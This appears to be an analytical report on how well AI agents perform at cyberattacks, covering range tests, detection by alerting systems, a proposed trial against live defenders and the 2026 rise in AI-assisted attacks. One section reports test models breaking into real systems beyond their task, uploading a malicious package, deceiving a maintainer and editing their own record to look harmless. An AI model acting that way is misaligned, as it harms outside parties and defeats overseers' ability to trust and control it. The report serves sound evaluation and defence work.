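Several models found and exploited critical flaws that AISI had not known about and has since fixed. In the most striking case, a model combined five steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this attack path. It was short compared with those in AISI's ranges, but nobody had designed it as a test.

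AISI says many of the issues found by reading the source code were less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit in practice, though it doesn't give an error rate. Sorting them took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that the method with the least preparation needed the most human work overall. Defenders face the same false-alarm problem in large codebases. *When AI leaves the lab*, by the British government's cyber coordination centre (GC3), describes a pilot on government departments' code in which filtering out low-confidence findings kept the human review focused.

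AISI also recorded which alerts the agents set off, information the other trials mostly lack. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't say whether anyone responding to those alerts would have stopped the agent in time.

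### Which conditions remain untested

Each of these tests supplied some of the conditions that the older ranges lacked.

| Condition | Zero Energy | AgentCyberRange | University network | AISI's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted route | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clutter | Little | Yes, simulated | Yes | Some |
| Automated defences | Yes, with some switched off | In some networks | Yes | Yes |
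| Defenders free to throw the agent out | No | Simulated, in some networks | No | Not reported |
| Alarms lower the score | No | No | No | No |

The planted route is now the least important condition, because models have succeeded without one in a hardened simulation, on a university network and in a government cloud. Agents can therefore find routes that no designer has hidden for them, contrary to what some critics think.

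The evidence on clutter is weaker because most of it comes from older models and the strongest result, on Zero Energy, comes from an unusually tidy network. Clutter slowed the agents down on AgentCyberRange, but on the university network it gave ARTEMIS more to find.

The main gap between the tests and live networks is active defence. A simulated defender that reacts to failed logins is a start, and some of Irregular's private scenarios contain monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. But neither matches a human team that knows its own network, can ask a colleague whether an odd login was theirs, and can disconnect a machine.

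Defenders could also change which model looks more dangerous. Ord's half-life formula fits this case as well. If defenders have an even chance of stopping an intruder in every *d* hours, an attack that needs *T* hours succeeds with probability

P = 2^(−T/d)

The table applies this formula to the median times on Zero Energy. The response times are invented, and the formula assumes that the models would otherwise always succeed.

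| Defenders' even chance of stopping the intruder | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 8 hours | 26% | 2% |
| Within 24 hours | 64% | 29% |
| Within 72 hours | 86% | 66% |

The two models had the same perfect score on Zero Energy, but against defenders who respond within a day or so, one would succeed more than twice as often as the other. Speed affects little besides cost in a range without defenders, but it could decide the outcome of a real attack. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a faster agent is also noisier, which would shorten *d*. An agent that tried to stay hidden would probably need longer, and the published results aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

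### A trial with working defenders

CISA's exercises are close to the trial that would settle whether success carries over to defended, live networks. An organisation agrees to be attacked, and a few of its managers know when the attack will happen, but its security team does not. In the trial, an AI agent would replace the human attackers or, better, both would attack the same organisation at different times. Without the human comparison, the agent's success would be hard to interpret. CISA's attackers got deep into both of their targets, so an agent that did the same might only have shown that the networks were weak.

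The order of the attackers would have to vary between organisations, because a security team that has just dealt with one intruder will be more alert to the next. Each attacker should start outside the network in some attempts and with a foothold inside it in others. Each organisation would also need someone who could cut the agent off immediately, because models have already strayed into systems outside their tests.

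Scoring matters as much as the setup. A single mark for reaching the goal would repeat the fault of the existing ranges. Evaluators should record how long the agent took to reach its goal, when the first alert appeared, when a person first acted on it, and when the defenders had removed the agent from every machine. An agent should pass if it steals the data before anyone looks at the alerts, however many it raised, and fail if the defenders remove it first, even if it would have solved Zero Energy.

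The trial would need many organisations, because repeated attacks on one would mostly measure that organisation's security team. If a model attacked 20 organisations and failed every time, its true success rate against similar ones could still be as high as 14%. The organisations that volunteer would probably be better defended than average, since a company with no working security team has little reason to invite the test. At Zero Energy's median cost, the tokens for 20 attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $3,400, far less than the staff time needed to approve the attacks, supervise them and clean up afterwards.

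## Do better scores show up as more attacks?

Even a good trial against working defenders would show only how often a model succeeds when someone attacks with it, not how many attacks take place. By the summer of 2026, models were completing whole simulated intrusions and Project Glasswing had counted thousands of vulnerabilities, but officials saw no matching rise in attacks. Attacks rose sharply that autumn.

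### Ability and incidence

A published count of AI attacks depends on two things that SaferAI's formula for expected damage leaves out, because someone has to notice each attack and then link it to AI:

reported AI attacks = attackers × targets per attacker × chance of success × share noticed × share linked to AI

A benchmark score is evidence only about the chance of success. With invented numbers, the other factors can easily outweigh it:

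| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using AI | 20 | 200 |
| Targets per attacker | 50 | 500 |
| Chance of success per target | 2% | 1% |
| **Successful attacks** | **20** | **1,000** |
| Share noticed | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those linked to AI | 20% | 60% |
| **Reported AI attacks** | **2** | **300** |

If many more people start using a cheap, weaker model, successful attacks could rise 50-fold and reported ones 150-fold even though each attempt is half as likely to work. Conversely, if a developer keeps its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, that model's score can double without causing any extra attacks.

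Attackers need a motive and some skill as well as access to AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals. CSIS argued in the spring that moderately skilled groups gain the most. They know enough to catch a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work quickly, whereas beginners often can't tell when the code they get is wrong. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, said much the same in December. The attack tools are free, but criminals are still learning to run them, and some on Russian-language forums offer to work unpaid in exchange for lessons. Gray expects a bigger change if someone starts selling a service that runs the tools for the buyer.

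Faster patching can raise or lower the number of attacks. A fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is in systems that haven't been patched. According to CSIS, attackers now start scanning for a new vulnerability within minutes of its publication.

Attribution is unreliable too. CSIS points out that AI-written code lacks the personal habits analysts use to recognise an author. People can also mistake technical faults for attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials blamed technical faults for most of a series of technology outages in the United States in autumn 2026. Some statistics are also ambiguous because of how they count attacks. CSIS cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. That number could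 rise without any extra attacks, because when a group starts using AI, the attacks it was already making are added to the count.

### The campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign labelled GTG-1002. Attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

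The share of the work an agent does is a poor guide to its chance of success, since it can do 90% of the work in an attack that fails. If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers broke into roughly one target in seven. That is one of the few published real-world success rates, but it is hard to use because the attackers chose the targets, nobody knows how a purely human team would have done against them, and Anthropic shut down accounts as it found them, which may have ended attacks that would have succeeded.

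Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how the model regularly reported access it didn't have, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Checking which stolen passwords worked and which findings were worth pursuing slowed the operators down. This is the same false-alarm problem seen in large codebases, except that here the attackers had to deal with it.

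CSIS treats the campaign as an early exception. It considers the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. In that breach, one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers but directed every stage. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on Irregular's complete attack scenarios. Skilled people evidently still found such models very useful, because they could supply the steps and judgement that the models lacked. A score of zero for a model working alone therefore doesn't mean that its users will fail.

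### Models that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, models being tested at four AI developers got into real outside systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that a Meta model entered another company's systems. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's Gemini got into three companies.

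Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

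*Incident Report*, from the British institute AISI, covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive the maintainer who had to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

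AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Martin reports that most of the break-ins relied on basic weaknesses, so the developers' cases prove only that models can break into weakly protected systems. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because nobody has published how many systems the models tried. Gemini's three companies could be three out of five or three out of 50,000. The models also ended up wherever they found a way in, so their successes reflect the security of the weakest systems they came across rather than that of an average company. Developers may also have missed some cases. AISI caught its own through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began, and is now auditing past evaluations for similar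 cases.

AISI reported that Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These figures measure how often the agents went beyond their task, but not how often they succeeded when they did. The rates also may not apply elsewhere, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the task's scope to solve it.

The refusal is also limited evidence about human defenders, whom the cyber ranges leave out, because a person looked at the agent's submission and stopped it. AISI adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

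### Counting the attacks of 2026

On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks so far. By 3 November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and warned that Britain might face an "unprecedented rise" in incidents.

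Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses written for authorised security testing. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

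Attacks began rising in September, yet the rise was not visible in early November. Victims may have taken weeks to discover and report the attacks. Or attacks may have been increasing all along, but by less than the number of known flaws. Either way, an official statement that attacks have not yet risen can be about two months out of date.

Other agencies later reported similar incidents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions of this kind. Italy described agents that took over large numbers of systems within hours, without human help.

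On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of AI-automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (A presidential order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The bureau gave no incident count, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

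These warnings agree on the direction but contain almost no numbers. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, has published some, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"):

| 2026 | Reports of leaks | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
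| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. The previous fiscal year had 1,256 reports in total, according to *Double Trouble* (2026).

One attack can lead to several reports, though. The commission warns in a footnote that when a company has outsourced its data handling, both the company and its contractor may report the same incident. On 13 November, a single attack on Plaid, which runs a data service for other businesses, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

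A different count supports a smaller rise. The Turkish news site Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents in Japan for the whole of October, 138% more than in September. So the increase was probably real, but it may have been closer to twofold than fivefold. Reports of leaks also rose in South Korea. 유 (2026), in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*, reported that the 2026 total had passed twice the previous year's by late November.

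The commission's table also doesn't show which attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of them "are thought to" have done so.

### A delay or a cheaper tool?

One explanation for what happened in the autumn is that attackers needed time to catch up with the best models. AISI estimates that open models lag the best models by four to seven months. Counting from Mythos Preview in April 2026, comparable open models would arrive between August and November. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once, in July, slightly before that period.

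The other explanation is that attacks became cheaper rather than better. ARTEX, a free framework for security testing, came out in July, and criminals were misusing it by August. It kept spreading after its removal from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers. The NCSC names cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones as the other factors.

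Both explanations predict a rise in the autumn, so the timing doesn't show which is right. But they predict different victims. If attackers had caught up with the best models of April, better-protected organisations should be getting hacked, sometimes through flaws nobody knew about. If attacks had only become cheaper, there should be many more attacks on the usual weak targets.

Official descriptions mostly fit the second pattern. CISA says the frameworks don't change the methods attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Japan's national cyber office found that poor basic security lay behind several of the country's breaches, though it also pointed to attackers' use of AI (梅林, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*).

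But agencies only see the attacks that someone detects. A noisy attack with a well-known tool is the easiest kind to recognise, especially since the FBI has published ways to identify ARTEX. A quiet attack through an unknown flaw might be missing from the record. Otto reports that investigators have linked breaches at the CIA and the US Treasury to these frameworks, so not all the victims were obvious weak targets.

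The two explanations also overlap, because a free framework is useless without a model good enough to run it. Most likely, open models became good enough around the middle of the year, and free tools then determined when attacks rose and by how much. If so, the scores of the best closed models predicted the autumn's attacks poorly, and those of the best freely available model would have predicted them better.

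Decoy systems could provide better evidence than official warnings because they record failed attempts and don't depend on a victim noticing the attack. Researchers could set up decoys at several levels of difficulty and leave them unchanged for a year. If attempts multiplied but attackers broke into only the easy decoys, that would mean attacks took less effort than before, whereas break-ins at the harder ones too would mean attackers had become more capable. The best attackers might recognise the decoys and avoid them, so the results would mostly describe ordinary criminals.

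### Why defenders can't simply do the same

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had predicted in September that AI-enabled attacks would grow. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", and its argument doesn't depend on how good the models are. Attackers face largely technical problems with clear results, such as whether an exploit works, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defence often has no clear sign of success. It also takes place on the systems it is meant to protect, so a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cause the disruption that the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

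The contrast is less sharp than Chismon suggests. Some defensive work has a clear signal, such as a crash that confirms a suspected flaw. Defenders have used AI most to search for flaws, judging by the record number of fixes. Attackers lack a clear signal in some of their work because intruders are rarely told that someone has noticed them. This may be one reason models have improved so little at avoiding detection. The NCSC also finds the current frameworks easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be less so.

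Chismon and the FBI also seem to disagree about how much defenders should automate. The FBI wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have people review these actions afterwards, because AI-driven attacks move too fast for a person to approve each action first. The NCSC's own guidance allows for this by suggesting that organisations judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An administrator can restore a revoked password in minutes, so a false alarm does little harm. Shutting down a hospital's network on a false alarm would be much worse, and few organisations are likely to let a model do that on its own.
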